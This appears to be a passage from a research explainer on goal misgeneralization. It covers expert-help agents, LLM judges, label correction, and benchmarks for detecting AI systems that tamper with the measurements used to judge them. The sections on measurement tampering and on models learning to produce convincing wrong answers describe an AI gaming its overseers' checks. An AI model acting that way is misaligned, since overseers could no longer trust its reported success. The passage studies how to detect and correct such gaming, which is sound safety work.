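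These methods differ in how much computation they need. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing approach of this kind as needing a lot of computation. DivDis takes about twice as long per training step as ordinary training, because each step processes a batch of unlabeled examples as well as a labeled batch. Extra heads add little time, since they share the rest of the network.

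The few labels needed for the final choice can be the hardest to obtain. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests ensembles, and methods that combine labeled easy tasks with unlabeled hard ones, on data where features other than truth are prominent. The researchers use correct labels to evaluate the methods, but note that developers wouldn't have these labels for tasks beyond human ability.

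### Let the agent ask for help

Developers can also leave the agent as it is and let it hand control to an expert in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and an expert agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it was unsure which action to take, the expert chose for it.

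The agent got the coin more often with help than without, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after running past the coin. The researchers also tried a program that detects unusual observations from either the image or the agent's internal features. None of these methods did better than asking at random moments, probably because random requests often came before the agent had missed the coin.

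Trinh and colleagues got much better timing by training a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to ask, though a developer usually couldn't do this. With the image as input, this policy asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the agent's internal features as input, it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and it tended to ask near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

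A larger comparison also found that random requests for help are hard to beat. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better, so the methods could improve a lot. The test tasks were unfamiliar in many ways and the experts were programs, so the results are only indirect evidence about proxies and human experts.

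The expert's decisions can also become training data, since any that contradict the proxy help separate it from the intended goal. For proxy B, however, the model may not detect anything unusual about a convincing wrong answer, so the company would do better to have experts check answers at random than to wait for the model to flag them.

### Use a language model as judge

A language model may know enough about a task to notice a proxy that the developers missed. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this on the mouse that learns to go to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese:

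1. They trained the mouse for two thirds of the planned time, then gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its runs and asked how the training might fail to generalize.
2. GPT-4 suggested moving the cheese, so they ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, without training it there.
3. They paired up 158 of these runs in 1,800 ways and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. They asked twice, in both orders, because GPT-4 tended to prefer the second run.
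4. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the rest of the mouse's training, in the original mazes.

In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It also listed other possible problems. One published answer listed eight in total, including the cheese's location, so a developer would still have to decide which to investigate.

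Nait El Barj and Sautory varied the size of the region in which the cheese could appear during the original training. The corrected reward improved performance in new mazes for seven region sizes, but not for size 1, the only size at which the cheese was always in the corner. This makes sense because the reward model could penalize the mouse for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the mouse never met that situation in the original mazes. The researchers assumed that developers couldn't train in the new mazes. A developer who can train in them should use the corrected reward there.

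GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes. Half of the paths reached the cheese, so guessing would have scored 50%. A judge can be useful even if it can't do the task, but 23% is a high error rate for labels. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes in mazes. For proxy B, the company would also need evidence that the judge doesn't accept the same wrong answers as the company's graders, for example by testing it on planted errors.

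### Improve the labels

Because the grades follow proxy B whenever a wrong answer is convincing, the company needs labels from a better source. It could start by paying experts to check a random sample. Suppose wrong answers that fooled the grader make up 2% of all graded answers. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a sample of 149 answers then has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Half of the company's answers passed, and an answer that fooled the grader must be among them, so the experts can save work by checking only passes:

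| Answers the experts check | Share they would identify | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, if experts miss one fault in five | 1.6% | 186 |
| All answers, if experts miss nothing | 2% | 149 |
| Passes only, if experts miss nothing | 4% | 74 |

If an expert check costs $50 and an ordinary grade costs $1, checking 74 passes costs as much as 3,700 more ordinary grades, which would contain no evidence against proxy B.

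A grader may also pass a wrong answer by accident. If graders press the wrong button 1% of the time, these slips account for about one in five of the wrong answers that pass. The company can have a second grader mark each of these answers. The second grader would catch nearly all of the slips but would probably pass the convincing wrong answers again.

Finding one convincing wrong answer proves that the grades sometimes depart from the goal, but not that the model follows proxy B. The company can investigate that by testing whether the model accepts such answers. It would need about 100 of them to measure the acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points, so the experts would have to check around 2,500 passes. A high acceptance rate could still mean that the model can't detect the faults, in which case it needs better features as well as better labels.

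Adding the corrected labels to the old data wouldn't be enough. About 2,000 of the 100,000 graded answers were wrong but fooled the grader. If the experts correct 100 of these, proxy B disagrees with those 100 labels in the combined data, while the goal disagrees with the 1,900 left uncorrected, so ordinary training would still favour proxy B. The company would have to give each checked answer more than 19 times the weight of an unchecked one, or use the checked answers separately.

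*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies AI systems that might interfere with the measurements people use to judge them. It describes a method that first trains a model to predict the measurements, then freezes the model and fits a small classifier to its features, using only a trusted set of examples whose measurements are accurate. This can work if the model's features already distinguish real success from fake success.

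Another method in the same benchmark uses several measurements of the same outcome. If they contradict each other, something like tampering has probably happened, so the researchers train a classifier to recognize such cases. Daniels and colleagues tested this method on two of the benchmark's datasets, where it ranked a real success above a fake one 98.5% and 96.1% of the time. The original benchmark figures were 95% and 86%, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that random differences in training explain the gap. On the first dataset, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method without using any measurements from the untrusted data.

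ACE learned from labels on the trusted data and treated the untrusted data as unlabeled. The company could copy this by using grades only for questions its graders reliably grade correctly, and treating harder ones as unlabeled. But about 10% of the apparent successes in ACE's untrusted data were fake, compared with 4% of the company's passes, so the company might need to add questions that its graders often misgrade.

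For some tasks, the correct answer becomes known later. A company can grade a weather forecast when the model writes it and again after the forecast day, or grade a program after reading it and again after a year of use. If a convincing answer turns out to be wrong, the later label contradicts proxy B. The company has to wait for these labels, and some are noisy because a sensible forecast can fail by bad luck. The model may also learn to be accurate on forecasts but merely convincing on questions that no later event will settle, so the company would still need experts to check a sample of those answers.
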